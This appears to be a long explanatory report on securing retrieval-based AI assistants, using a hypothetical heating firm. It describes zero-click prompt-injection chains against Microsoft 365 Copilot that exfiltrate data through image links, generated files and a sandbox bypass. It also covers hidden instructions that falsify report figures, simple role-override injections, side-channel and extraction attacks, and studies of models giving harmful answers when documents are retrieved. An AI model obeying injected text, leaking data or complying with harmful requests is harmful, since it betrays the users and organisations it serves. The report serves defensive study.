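All three attack chains start like EchoLeak, with a hostile email that can stay unread throughout the attack, according to Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026), which summarizes the account in the security publication BleepingComputer. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Microsoft's injection classifiers failed to stop any of them.

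The chains differ in how the data gets out. One (CVE-2026-124115) put it in the address of an image, and Bing passed it on. This is close to SearchLeak's route, except that the victim no longer had to click on anything. Cato first reported to Microsoft on 29 July, six weeks after Varonis published SearchLeak, so any changes Microsoft had made by then left some version of the Bing route open.

Another chain (CVE-2026-124132) made Copilot create a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing an address with the data in it, so checking the text of the answer would not have caught the attack. Microsoft's servers process new files in the background, and they requested the address while doing so. Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, reports that in Cato's tests this happened one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, whether or not anyone opened the file.

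The last chain (CVE-2026-78501) used Copilot's code interpreter, which runs small Python programs in a sandbox, an environment that is supposed to be isolated. Microsoft promises in its documentation that no network traffic enters or leaves the sandbox. Cato's researchers found a way around the restriction and sent data directly to an outside server. A customer who relied on the documentation in a risk assessment would have concluded that data could not leave this way.

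Any one of the three routes was enough. An attacker might also have combined them, though Cato did not demonstrate all three running together.

Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August 2026. Microsoft fixed the code interpreter on 17 September, the generated files on 11 November and the Bing route on 15 November. The first fix took between four and seven weeks, and the other two took about 12 to 16. Microsoft made the changes on its own servers and customers have nothing to install, as Faisal (2026) notes in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*.

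Microsoft has published a record for the code-interpreter flaw, whose score rose from 7.4 to 8.6 on review. But when Cato's report came out, the identifiers for the other two flaws were still only reserved, with no public details. Cato concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak.

### What the cases have in common

| Case | Arrival and trigger | Data in reach | Way out | Defences that failed | Fixed |
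|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Email; employee asks a routine question | Everything in the prompt, including retrieved emails and files | Image address, via Teams | Injection classifier, link removal, image-site list, source citations | May 2025 |
| Reprompt | Link; user clicks | Personal details, recent files, past chats | Requests to the attacker's server | Leak check that covered only the first request | January 2026 |
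| Gemini calendar flaw | Invitation; user asks about meetings | Private meetings | New calendar event | Calendar privacy controls | By January 2026 |
| SearchLeak | Link; employee clicks | Emails, calendar and files open to the employee | Image address, via Bing | Late clean-up of the answer, image-site list | By June 2026 |
| ReLeak: images | Email; employee makes a routine request | Emails and files open to the employee | Image address, via Bing | Injection classifier | 15 November 2026 |
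| ReLeak: files | Email; employee makes a routine request | Emails and files open to the employee | Address in a generated file, via Microsoft's background processing | Injection classifier | 11 November 2026 |
| ReLeak: code | Email; employee makes a routine request | Emails and files open to the employee | Direct connection from the sandbox | Injection classifier, network isolation | 17 September 2026 |

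In four of the seven chains, one of Microsoft's own servers made the final request to the attacker. Permitting a service that will fetch any address on request in effect permits every address, even if the service seems reasonable to permit, as Bing does for loading images on a Microsoft page. Web developers have known about this type of flaw for more than a decade. Prompt injection gives an outsider a way to reach it and include the company's data in the request.

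Several safeguards also protected data at one point but not at another. In Reprompt, the leak check did not cover the second request. In SearchLeak, the clean-up ran after the browser had acted, and in ReLeak, the files sent out data after the conversation had ended.

None of the injection chains needed to break the user's permissions, because the attacker used the access of whoever asked the question. This distinguishes them from faults such as the one, since fixed, in which Copilot summarised emails labelled confidential despite a company's data protection policy. At the heating firm, a hostile ticket would be most dangerous if an HR officer retrieved it, because the same prompt might contain personnel files that the officer is entitled to see.

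The fixes blocked particular routes of attack, but there is little sign that they resolved the underlying confusion between content and instructions. The clearest evidence is a flaw in Copilot for Word that Håkon Måløy disclosed in July 2026, described in The Hacker News' *Microsoft Copilot for Word Can Copy Hidden Prompts Into New Documents* (2026). Hidden instructions in a source document made Copilot halve every financial figure in a report and copy the instructions, in white text, into the finished file. When Copilot used that file for the next report, the same thing happened, even though the original document was gone. The harm was false figures, and no data had to leave the company.

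Måløy had reported the problem 144 days earlier. Microsoft first blocked the wording he had used, then moved Copilot to a newer model, GPT-5.5. With modified instructions, the full chain worked again on the even newer GPT-5.6, and this type of attack still worked on the day he published. This is only one case, but it suggests that waiting for a better model may not solve the problem for customers.

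### What disclosures cannot show

All of these are researchers' demonstrations. Reddy and Gujral (2025) call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, which is accurate in that the product was in use. There is no public evidence that a criminal used EchoLeak or ReLeak against a company, and The Hacker News reported no exploitation of the Word flaw.

The evidence that no customers were affected is stronger for EchoLeak than for ReLeak. Microsoft confirmed this for EchoLeak, and it was probably in a good position to check because the stolen data would have passed through its Teams servers. For ReLeak, the published statement comes from Cato, which knows of no affected customers but can't see most companies' traffic. The summary line of Faisal's article credits Cato's statement to Microsoft, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

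The absence of known victims is also less reassuring when an attack is hard to notice. The EchoLeak attack kept its email out of the list of sources, and Gemini gave its user a normal answer. An employee who lost data in either attack would have had no reason to report anything.

Disclosures also leave out failed attacks. Cato used AI agents to write test prompts, study Copilot's refusals and adjust the next attempt, but the press accounts do not give the number of attempts that Copilot refused. Without that number, it is hard to judge a defence. A classifier that stops 99% of attempts would let through ten out of 1,000, and a disclosure would describe one of those ten. A classifier that stops only half would produce the same kind of report. Vendors know how many injections their filters block, or at least detect, in a month, but a list of disclosed flaws does not include that number.

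Readers can't use the list to rank products either. Copilot appears in six of the seven rows partly because it is widely used and because two security companies, Cato and Varonis, have repeatedly examined it. Both sell security products, and Ravia's report ends by recommending Aim Labs' own guardrails, so they have a commercial reason to publish striking results. But Microsoft patched the flaws, which supports the results. The list is also incomplete. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, for instance, describes another set of patched Copilot flaws, and TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* covers one more from Varonis that again began with a link.

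To find out whether it was attacked, a company has to check its own records. Nexo Causal lists the ones an investigator would need: outside emails received in the period, Copilot's answers that contained image addresses, the browser's requests to external sites, and a log of the mailboxes and files Copilot searched. The investigator would then try to match a hostile email to an employee's question and an outgoing request. The browser's records would be of little use for the ReLeak chain that used generated files, because the request there came from Microsoft's servers.

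## How do users come to see documents they are not cleared to read?

The search ranks chunks by relevance alone, so the warehouse worker who asks why a colleague is away can end up reading medical notes. The heating firm has to add a permission check, and how well it works depends partly on where in the process it runs.

### Relevance and permission

Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, give the rule that a safe search has to follow. It should return only the documents in this set:

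{d ∈ D : relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit}

D is the corpus, q is the question, d is a document and u is the user. The threshold θ is the lowest relevance score that counts as a match, and P is the policy that sets which documents each user may read. A document must match the question and the policy must permit the user to read it, so even a very relevant document is excluded if the user lacks permission.

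To see what happens without the policy condition, Arceo and Narsing invented three departments (finance, engineering and legal) that shared one search system. They call the departments tenants, meaning groups that share software but must not see each other's data. Each department had 100 documents of about 512 tokens, on partly overlapping subjects. They then sent 300 probes in which a user from one department asked for another's documents, and counted a leak whenever the search returned at least one forbidden chunk.

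Without permission checks, 98% to 100% of the probes leaked. With them, none did.

The figure is high partly because every probe asked for something the user wasn't allowed to have. It shows that an ordinary search does nothing to prevent a leak, but not how often employees would ask such questions. In another test, which used artificial embeddings to make the departments' documents look very similar, 52% of queries leaked. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026), which studies what assistants remember from earlier conversations, found forbidden items in 82% of 100,000 prompts when the search ignored permissions.

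The zero follows from the rule itself, provided that the system identifies each user correctly, every document keeps the owner recorded at indexing, and the database applies the filter. Arceo and Narsing treat the language model as liable to leak anything it receives, so the check has to happen before the software builds the prompt.

The check added about 19 milliseconds to a search: about 14 to contact the server that confirms the user's identity, about 5 to find the right department's store, and less than 1 to evaluate the policy. The model itself took three to seven seconds through a commercial service, so no employee would notice the delay from the check.

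Arceo and Narsing compared a set-up in which the user's own application coordinates the searches and model calls with one in which a server does so. The server version took about three seconds longer per answer. Neither version leaked with the check switched on, but an employee who tampers with the application on a laptop can make it skip the check. The server version therefore seems worth the extra three seconds for personnel files.

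They also sent 90 prompt injections to each version, in which the user told the model to override its instructions, claimed a higher role, pretended to be debugging the system or manipulated the context. None of the injections returned another department's data when the version had permission checks, but without them 80% did in the application version and 62% in the server version.

This is weaker evidence about injection than it may seem, because the injections leaked less often than the plain questions had, and the forbidden chunks arrived through normal relevance ranking. The permission check ignores the wording of the question, so no wording can change its result. The test covered only direct injections, and the check would not stop an injection in a ticket that an HR officer's question retrieves.

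### Where to put the check

A firm can filter inside the search, filter the results after the search but before building the prompt, or give the model everything and ask it to withhold what the user may not see. Suppose the assistant passes on three chunks (k = 3), and the warehouse worker asks why the colleague is away and who is covering. The full ranking begins like this:

| Rank | Chunk | Score | May the worker read it? |
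|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Personnel file: note on the colleague's operation | 0.86 | No |
| 2 | Personnel file: plan for the return to work | 0.83 | No |
| 3 | Wiki: this week's warehouse rota | 0.78 | Yes |
| 4 | Wiki: who covers for absent staff | 0.74 | Yes |
| 5 | Wiki: how to report an absence | 0.70 | Yes |

The three approaches put different text in front of the model:

| Approach | Ranks that reach the prompt | Result |
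|---|---|---|
| Ask the model to withhold | 1, 2, 3 | The worker learns of the operation if the model slips |
| Filter after the search | 3 | No leak, but the page on who covers is missing |
| Filter inside the search | 3, 4, 5 | No leak, and the model has three usable chunks |

Filtering after the search is popular because it works with any search software. The developer needs only the search results and a service that checks who may read each document. OpenFGA's *RAG Authorization*, the documentation for one such service, describes the service's permission checks as suitable for any vector database (a database that stores and searches embeddings).

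The obvious repair for the missing chunks is to fetch more than three and then filter. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026) works out how many the search must fetch:

k′ ≥ τ

where k′ is the number fetched and τ is the position of the k-th permitted chunk in the unfiltered ranking. In the example, the third permitted chunk is in fifth place, so τ is 5 and fetching five is enough. But τ changes with the user and the question, and the developer cannot know it in advance. If 60 personnel notes outranked the rota, the search would have to fetch at least 63 chunks.

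Arceo and Narsing measured what happens when the number is too small. Their search fetched five times as many chunks as it needed, then removed the forbidden ones. They reported recall, the share of the chunks that belonged in the user's top five and actually arrived there:

| Chunks in the index | Recall, filter after search | Recall, filter inside search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1,000 | 0.100 | 1.000 |
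| 10,000 | 0.010 | 1.000 |
| 50,000 | 0.002 | 1.000 |

No restricted text leaked at any collection size. But with 50,000 chunks, the search almost never returned the text the user was allowed to read, and a firm whose employees kept complaining about empty answers might be tempted to relax the access check.

Filtering after the search does not always cause this collapse. In *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, it lost nothing compared with filtering before ranking, because the search fetched 20 items and at most eight of them could be forbidden. The heating firm could probably filter results for wiki questions after the search without much harm. Questions about staff are riskier, since personnel files would fill the top of the ranking.

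Checking permissions before ranking can also improve the answers. In the same study, recall was about 30 percentage points higher than when permissions were not checked, because forbidden items no longer took up places in the ranking.

Namboothiri calls this order authorization-first retrieval. Permissions determine which chunks the search may consider, and the search ranks only those by relevance. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) describes a strict version in which the software checks labels on a list of candidates and fetches the text of only those that pass. It is strict partly because a ranking computed from sensitive text can itself reveal something about that text.

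### Two figures that need their context

*Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 118 papers on RAG defences and concludes that late permission checks are much riskier than early ones. Its main evidence is Namboothiri's 2026 finding that filtering documents only after retrieval exposed unauthorised context in 86.1% of base queries.

The 86.1% figure probably counts forbidden chunks that the search fetched before the filter ran, not cases in which users saw forbidden text. The latter would contradict the two experiments above, in which filters after the search let no forbidden text through to the prompt. The fetched chunks can still cause trouble even if no employee reads them, for example by ending up in a log or in a reranker that an outside company runs.

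Liu and colleagues also credit row-level security with reducing leakage from 0.2% to zero. Row-level security is a database feature that attaches the permission rule to the table, so the rule applies to every query even if a programmer forgets it. The figures come from *Beyond Similarity Search* (Budigi and Sirigiri, 2026), which compared a conventional design, with search and permissions in separate places, against a single PostgreSQL database.

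The 0.2% is two queries out of 1,000 in a simulation of bugs in the application's filter code, so the rate depends on which bugs the simulation included. The query printed in the paper also doesn't rely on row-level security. It limits the results with a WHERE clause, a list of conditions that the programmer writes into each query and could leave out.

The argument for putting the rule in the database is still sound, because it prevents a kind of mistake that programmers make, but the experiment adds little to that argument. Budigi and Sirigiri's timings are more useful. A search restricted by tenant and category took 0.46 milliseconds in the single database and 1.77 milliseconds in the conventional design, so an early check need not slow the search down.

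### Asking a model to decide

Permission labels take work to maintain, and many firms have unlabelled documents. Firms may therefore be tempted to describe each role in plain language and let a language model judge who may know what.

Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues (2025) built such a filter in *ARBITER*. For each question, a model works out which roles could reasonably ask it and compares them with the user's role. The same model later checks the answer. Because companies don't share their confidential files, the team tested the filter with 603 spell descriptions from the game Dungeons & Dragons, each tagged with the character classes that may cast the spell. The system was supposed to block 261 of the 389 test queries.

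The best of four models made the right decision 85% of the time, while a simple static filter that compared the user's role with each document's tags was right 91% of the time. The other three models scored 8 to 17 percentage points below the filter. These scores look better than they are, since a filter that refused every question would have been right 67% of the time.

For security, the forbidden queries that got through matter most. The published rates imply about 23 of 261 for the best version of ARBITER and about 5 for the static filter with the same model. Some of the static filter's errors occurred because the rules of a famous game were in the model's training data, so it could answer without the retrieved documents. Its training data would not include a warehouse worker's operation, so a static filter should do better on real personnel files. Lorenzo and colleagues reasonably argue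 that their approach adapts faster when roles change, but they accept that it may be insufficient where a firm needs absolute guarantees.

Asking the model to withhold text that is already in the prompt works less well still. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PERMIT*, tested this on medical and administrative records that mixed fields the user could see with fields the user could not. They put the permission rules into the operator's instructions and measured how often the answer disclosed a restricted field:

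| Condition | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No permission rules | 96.8% | 97.0% |
| Rules in the instructions | 9.0% | 42.2% |
| Rules in the instructions, user attempts injection | 14.0% | Not reported |

The rules also made Qwen's permitted answers noticeably worse. The injections were as simple as telling the model to pretend that the user had administrator privileges.

Both models are small and date from 2024, so a current model would probably follow the rules more reliably. But even a leak rate of 1% would let a curious employee succeed by asking repeatedly. *Chain-of-Authorization* (2026) found that models without special training almost never refused unauthorised requests, while training on permissions brought refusals close to 100%. Sun and colleagues cut leakage to between 0% and 2.5% by adjusting the model's internal activations to match the user's permissions. The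 method has no formal guarantee, so they recommend it as an addition to ordinary access control. It also requires access to the model's internals.

When a record mixes permitted and restricted fields, the heating firm could split it before indexing, so that the number of leave days and the diagnosis become separate chunks with separate labels. The search can then return only the permitted chunks, without relying on the model to withhold the rest.

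### Permissions that are wrong or out of date

A permission filter enforces existing permissions, even when they are wrong. Suppose an HR officer once saved a salary spreadsheet in a wiki folder that every employee can open, and for years nobody had a reason to look there. The first time someone asks about pay, the assistant will find the spreadsheet and the permission check will approve it. A privacy survey by Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues, also titled *SoK*, notes that leakage can start at many points in a RAG system, beginning with how the organisation stores its data. The only remedy for the spreadsheet is to review who has access to it before indexing it.

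Missing permission labels can also expose protected documents. In an experiment by Liu and colleagues, 12.5% of the labels were missing and the system treated unlabelled documents as open to everyone. The model copied protected passages word for word in 9.4% to 12.5% of cases. Treating unlabelled documents as closed will hide some harmless pages, but employees will report a missing page sooner than they will report seeing one they shouldn't.

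Labels also go out of date. In Budigi and Sirigiri's conventional design, the search data lagged behind the document records by a negligible average of 3.54 milliseconds, but a firm that copies permissions into its search index every night has a lag of up to a day. If an officer leaves HR in the morning, the assistant may keep answering their questions from personnel files until that night's copy. Arceo and Narsing's guarantee doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that a document's ownership never changes.

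Restricted text can also reach a user without a search. To save money, an assistant may store its answers to common questions and reuse them. If it looks them up by the question alone, it can give the warehouse worker an answer written for an HR officer, and no permission check runs because no search takes place. Arceo and Narsing point out that conversation history also carries retrieved text from one turn to the next without another permission check, so the officer who has left HR could reopen an old chat and ask about the files in it. The firm can avoid both problems by storing answers separately for each set of permissions and repeating the check at every turn.

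The computer that runs the model may have its own cache. When two prompts begin with the same words, many systems reuse the calculations for that part. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of security in systems that connect models to outside tools, describes experiments in which researchers used this sharing to recover large portions of other users' questions. Giving each customer or department a separate cache prevents this but makes the system slightly slower.

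### The Copilot bug

In 2026, a fault in Microsoft 365 Copilot (tracked by Microsoft as CW1226324) caused it to summarise emails labelled confidential. Customers had set data protection policies that should have prevented Copilot from using those emails. Microsoft said that nobody had gained access to information they were not authorised to see.

The reply may well be accurate, and it would mean that Copilot respected the access boundary. But the customers' policies determined whether the assistant could process an email at all, whereas a reading permission determines which people may open it. A company might want to keep an email from the assistant even when the user can read it, because a hostile instruction in a prompt can reach any other text in the same prompt, as EchoLeak showed. A firm that relies on such labels therefore has to test them separately from its reading permissions.

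### Working out what the filter hides

A user can sometimes learn about hidden records from how a system behaves while hiding them. In *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control*, Espiritu and Cash (2026) demonstrated this on PostgreSQL, Elasticsearch and OpenSearch, which many companies use to store and search data.

The PostgreSQL attack works even when row-level security is on and never returns a forbidden row. For speed, the database sometimes finds all the rows that match a query before it applies the permission rule. The total time is then roughly

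time(Q, T) + time(P, Q(T))

where Q is the query, T is the table, Q(T) is the set of matching rows and P is the permission rule. If nothing matches, the rule has nothing to check and the second term is close to zero. If a hidden row matches, the user still gets an empty result, but it takes slightly longer to arrive.

Earlier researchers had used this delay to test one guess at a time, but Espiritu and Cash used it to test ranges of values. Suppose an employee can query a staff table that hides other people's salaries. The employee asks for salaries between 0 and 50,000, then between 0 and 25,000, and keeps halving the range, using the delay to decide which half to search next. About 20 steps are enough to find one value among a million, although each step needs repeated measurements because network delays vary. By combining conditions, the employee can then match each salary to a name and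 reconstruct the whole row.

Elasticsearch and OpenSearch leak information about hidden documents through their relevance scores. The score of a permitted document depends partly on how common the search term is across the whole collection, including the hidden documents. By watching the scores change, Espiritu and Cash recovered hidden words letter by letter and, in some cases, approximate passages of text.

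Espiritu works for MongoDB, which sells a competing database, but the attacks follow from documented features of the products. The attacker must send many precise queries and observe exact times or scores, which a chatbot usually doesn't allow. An employee of the heating firm types a question and waits several seconds for a model to write an answer. The risk would grow if the firm let the assistant write database queries on request or showed relevance scores next to its sources. Keeping personnel files in a separate index that only HR officers can search would prevent other employees' queries from searching the hidden rows.

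### Recovering text from embeddings

The index contains another copy of the documents in the form of embeddings, each a list of several hundred numbers. In an attack called embedding inversion, someone who obtains the embeddings runs a decoder, a model trained to turn them back into text. A firm might store the embeddings with less care than the files themselves because the numbers look meaningless.

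Liu and colleagues describe an experiment in which recovered text scored 83 out of 100 for similarity to the original wording. Encryption that still allowed searching reduced the score to 12. Results vary widely with the material. On clinical notes, a standard decoder recovered almost nothing, apparently because it handled medical language poorly. This should not reassure hospitals much, since an attacker could train a better decoder.

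Deleting a file may not remove the risk. Some vector databases only mark an embedding as deleted. Liu and colleagues review another study in which such embeddings remained recoverable until the index was rebuilt.

Some designs try to build the permissions into the embeddings themselves. Nouyep, Puys and Salva (2026), in *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality*, analysed several of them. In one, the software attaches an extra block of numbers, called an anchor, to every embedding. All documents under the same policy share an anchor, and the anchors of different policies have an inner product of zero. If M is the length of the anchor and the original embeddings have length 1, a question scores at least M² − 1 against any document under its own policy and at most 1 against any other, before a final scaling that doesn't affect the order. Every permitted document therefore ranks above every forbidden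 one if

M² > 2

With M = 1.5, for example, the worst permitted document scores at least 1.25. But this controls only the order of the documents. If a user's policy permitted only two documents and k were 3, a forbidden document would still rank third unless the system also set a minimum score.

In tests, these designs separated the policies well but did not keep the embeddings secret. An attacker who had a few hundred original embeddings and their protected versions could work out the transformation and recover other originals. Such pairs are hard to get for someone else's policy, and Nouyep and colleagues assume the attacker has help from the company hosting the database. The heating firm would be safer treating the index as if it contained the personnel files in plain text, with the same limits on who can copy it.

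## What may an answer reveal or say when the user is cleared to read the source?

An HR officer at the heating firm may open any personnel file, so the permission check lets the assistant use those files to answer the officer's questions. After that check, only the answer boundary limits how much of a file the assistant discloses and which subjects and claims its answer may contain.

### Using a document without giving it away

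Suppose a boiler manufacturer lets the firm index its repair manual on condition that nobody copies it. Engineers may ask the assistant about anything in the manual, but they don't get their own copy.

The manual and an employee's diagnosis need different protection. In their privacy survey *SoK*, Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues distinguish private information, such as a person's medical history, from confidential information, which parties have agreed to keep secret. The diagnosis is private, and a single word can disclose it. Revealing one torque setting from the confidential manual does little harm, since engineers consult it for such settings, but revealing 500 would amount to copying the manual.

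### Extraction over many questions

An engineer leaving for a competitor could rebuild the manual by asking question after question and saving the answers. Researchers call this knowledge extraction. *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Qi, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) compares six extraction methods and four defences on medical conversations, company emails, Harry Potter text and a Pokémon encyclopedia.

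Most extraction questions have two parts: some text that steers the search towards one area of the collection, and an order to repeat whatever the search returns. The attacker wants each question to bring back chunks that earlier questions missed. Qi and colleagues measure this with the ratio

different target chunks retrieved ÷ all chunks retrieved

where the total counts repeats. If ten questions retrieve three chunks each, and the 30 results include 12 different chunks, the ratio is 40%.

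DGEA, the method with the highest ratio, averaged 60.9% with no defence. Requiring retrieved chunks to meet a minimum similarity score cut this to 24.0%, because DGEA's artificial questions did not closely resemble the documents. Using a language model to screen incoming questions also blocked most of the attacks, since an order to repeat text is easy to recognise.

IKEA, a method that asks ordinary-looking questions on one topic after another, got past the screening. Its ratio was 31.3% with the minimum similarity score and 24.5% without, probably because the minimum removed irrelevant chunks from the total. Raising the minimum to 0.5 or more stopped nearly every attack, but the search also missed much of what legitimate users needed. IKEA yields paraphrases rather than exact text, which would matter to somebody pirating a novel but very little to an engineer who wants fault codes and torque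 settings.

### What defence papers measure

Most published research provides little evidence on whether a defence would stop that engineer. Liu and colleagues found this by sorting RAG defence papers by what their experiments measured, not by the protection they claimed to offer. They searched the literature up to July 2026, found 8,978 separate records and obtained 824 full texts that looked relevant. Two of 32 trained annotators coded each text independently, and another reviewer settled disagreements. The final set contained 118 papers. The annotators' agreement on each paper's primary endpoint, the main outcome it measured, was 0.867 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

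| Primary endpoint | Papers |
|---|---|
| Source wording in answers | 8 |
| Names, phone numbers and other identifiers in answers | 6 |
| Source text reconstructed by another route, such as embeddings | 7 |
| Mathematical privacy bounds and statistical proxies | 6 |
| Blocked access or retrieval | 26 |
| Detection that a system has used a document | 18 |
| Integrity, including poisoning, injection and attribution | 47 |

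The top three rows add up to 21 papers, or 17.8%, that mainly measured disclosure or reconstruction. Some of the other 97 may have measured these as secondary outcomes, but only 14 papers made the text of the answers their main concern.

The tests were also fairly easy. Fifty-one papers allowed the attacker one question, and only 11 let the attacker adapt later questions to earlier answers. Just 16 considered an authorised user, such as the engineer. It is therefore not very reassuring that 92% of the papers reported better protection. A firm buying a product with "RAG protection" should ask which row of the table the vendor tested.

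### A guard that stopped copying but not disclosure

Liu and colleagues then tested a defence that succeeded on one endpoint and failed on another. The defence, a guard, removed any run of eight words that also appeared in a protected document, even if the model had changed the formatting. They used 192 documents, half from Wikipedia and half from scientific papers, and wrote three factual questions about each that the attacker never saw. The attacker was automated and could ask up to three questions, choosing each after seeing the earlier answers, refusals and deletions.

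The results below are for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on the 40 protected documents that the search returned:

| Condition | Copied a passage of 20 tokens | Hidden facts recovered |
|---|---|---|
| No guard, three questions | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Guard, one question | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Guard, two questions | 0.0% | 5.0% |
| Guard, three questions | 0.0% | 48.3% |

The guard stopped verbatim copying, but the attacker still recovered almost half of the facts. For example, the guard would delete a sentence copied from the repair manual about tightening the burner bolts, but allow a new sentence that gave the same torque setting. A tester who stopped after two questions would have reported a leak of 5.0%, and there is no evidence that three questions is the worst case.

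The figure is uncertain because the test used only 40 documents, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 36.7% to 60.8%. The attacker also recovered 62.7% of the Wikipedia facts but only 24.4% of the scientific ones, and Qwen3-8B may have learned some of the Wikipedia facts in training. But the documents clearly contributed, since having the right document in the prompt raised recovery by 43.3 percentage points in a related test of up to seven questions without a guard. Human raters also judged a small sample of guarded answers, 18 from each of two models. In their judgment, 38.9% of the answers from Phi-4, a larger model, gave away a substantial part of the source, while none of Qwen3-8B's did.

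Even the 0.0% depends on the attack. When the attacker asked for a passage in pieces over four turns, the guard failed to stop 2.6% of the copying attempts that had succeeded without it on Qwen3-8B, and 7.7% on Phi-4. A version of the guard that checked the whole conversation instead of one answer at a time reduced both rates to zero.

### What stronger protection costs

The copying guard barely lowered Qwen3-8B's score on ordinary questions, from 0.349 to 0.346 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reducing the recovery of facts did more harm to ordinary answers. In the test with up to seven questions, a minimum similarity score lowered recovery from 42.5% to 32.5%, but a measure of how well ordinary answers covered the correct one also fell by 11.5 percentage points. Telling the model to summarise in its own words left recovery at 40.8%, a difference within the margin of error.

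Liu and colleagues found similar trade-offs in the papers they reviewed. One defence eliminated copying by dropping retrieved passages, but the overlap between the system's answers and the reference answers fell from 0.39 to 0.13. Replacing names and other details before indexing reduced search recall by up to 35%. A filter that blocked extraction in English still leaked in 7.5% of tests in Arabic and 17.5% in Swahili.

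Two designs change more than the wording of answers. *Highlight & Summarize*, by Cherubin and Paverd (2025), keeps the user's text away from the model that writes the answer, so the user cannot order that model to repeat its sources. Private-RAG gives each document a privacy budget, a mathematical limit on how much the answers may reveal about it, and permanently removes the document from the search once questions have used up the budget. This would stop an engineer who patiently kept asking questions, but the manual's most popular pages would disappear first.

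If the firm keeps diagnoses and leave days in separate records, the search can return the leave days alone, and the diagnosis may need none of these measures.

### Finding out whether a document is there

Sometimes a document's existence is itself secret. Suppose the firm offers customers a version of the assistant that may use internal fault reports to improve its advice but may not quote them. A customer's lawyer has a leaked copy of one report and wants to know whether the firm had it on file when a boiler failed.

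The lawyer can ask about details that appear only in that report, such as an unusual part number or the temperature at which a valve stuck. If the answers are right, the report is probably in the corpus. This is membership inference, and *E-MIA* (2026) describes a version that works like an exam. The attacker needs the document and access to the chatbot, but not to the index or the retrieved text. According to *E-MIA*, success depends mainly on whether the answers contain checkable details found only in that document. Mu and colleagues explain that answers also tend to be more accurate and consistent when the document is in the corpus, so an attacker can set a threshold or train a classifier to detect it. *Five Queries Are Enough* (2026) presents an attack designed to need only five questions.

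An attacker who guesses at random between two equally likely cases is right half the time, so researchers report the advantage over guessing:

advantage = accuracy − 0.5

Liu and colleagues cite a defence that adds controlled randomness when it builds the search collection. It reduced the attacker's accuracy from 70.22% to 53.60%, so the attacker's advantage over random guessing fell from about 20 percentage points to less than 4. Task accuracy dropped by 2.6%.

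Copyright owners use the same technique to find out whether someone has indexed their work, and 11 of the 15 papers on copyright or ownership in the survey mainly measure such detection. A successful detection shows that a system used the text, but not that any reader received it. For the heating firm, the permission check prevents membership inference on documents it keeps out of the search, but the lawyer's questions use a report that the assistant is allowed to consult.

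### Harmful answers from harmless documents

Retrieved documents can also make a model more likely to answer questions it should refuse. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) put 5,592 harmful questions to 11 models, with and without five Wikipedia passages on the subject. An automated judge labelled the answers as safe or unsafe. Eight of the 11 models gave markedly more unsafe answers with the passages. The share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2% for Llama 3 8B and stayed very low for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

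The obvious explanation is that the search had found harmful passages, but only 5.3% of the sets contained any. For Llama 3 8B, the overall rate breaks down as

0.947 × 7.9% + 0.053 × 31.5% ≈ 9.2%

where the first term comes from safe sets of passages and the second from unsafe ones. Unsafe passages were much more dangerous when they appeared, but safe ones accounted for about four-fifths of the unsafe answers. When An and colleagues read a sample, they found that models had sometimes turned the information to a new purpose. One used a passage about police tracking vehicles by GPS to give advice on evading the police. Other answers contained harmful details from the model's own training, even though the instructions limited it to the documents.

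The heating firm's assistant could fail in a similar way with a page that explains why nobody should bypass a boiler's flame sensor. If an employee asks how to keep a boiler running without the sensor, the assistant might turn the warning into instructions.

These models date from 2023 and 2024. Newer studies confirm part of the result. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, chose the documents themselves instead of relying on a search, so that they could separate the possible causes. They asked five open models 346 harmful questions and measured how often the model gave the correct answer:

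| Model | No documents | Answer in the documents | Related documents without the answer | Random documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Every model answered far more of the harmful questions when the documents contained the answer, even though all the documents came from Wikipedia. Related documents without the answer made little difference or even made the answers safer, except that automated judges rated Qwen's answers clearly more harmful with them than with no documents. An and colleagues found a stronger harmful effect from such documents, perhaps because some of their "safe" passages contained usable details, as the one about GPS did.

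Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) found a stronger effect in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*. They gave eight open models a web page with each harmful request and scored the answers from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The average score rose from 1.80 without a page to 2.66 with a relevant one. Even pages that warned against the behaviour raised it to 2.25, while unrelated pages did not raise it (1.72). The researchers think that a relevant page activates what the model already knows about the subject. Two findings support this explanation. The harmful details were often missing from the page, and models went back to refusing when the page's technical terms were masked.

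The warning pages had a smaller effect on most of six commercial models. The effect was 0.07 to 0.09 points for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet, but 0.61 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. None of the six is a leading model any more, and a current one may well hold up better. A firm that runs a small open model on its own servers should expect the problem, which won't show up in a vendor's safety scores if the model was tested without documents.

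### Keeping answers on the subject

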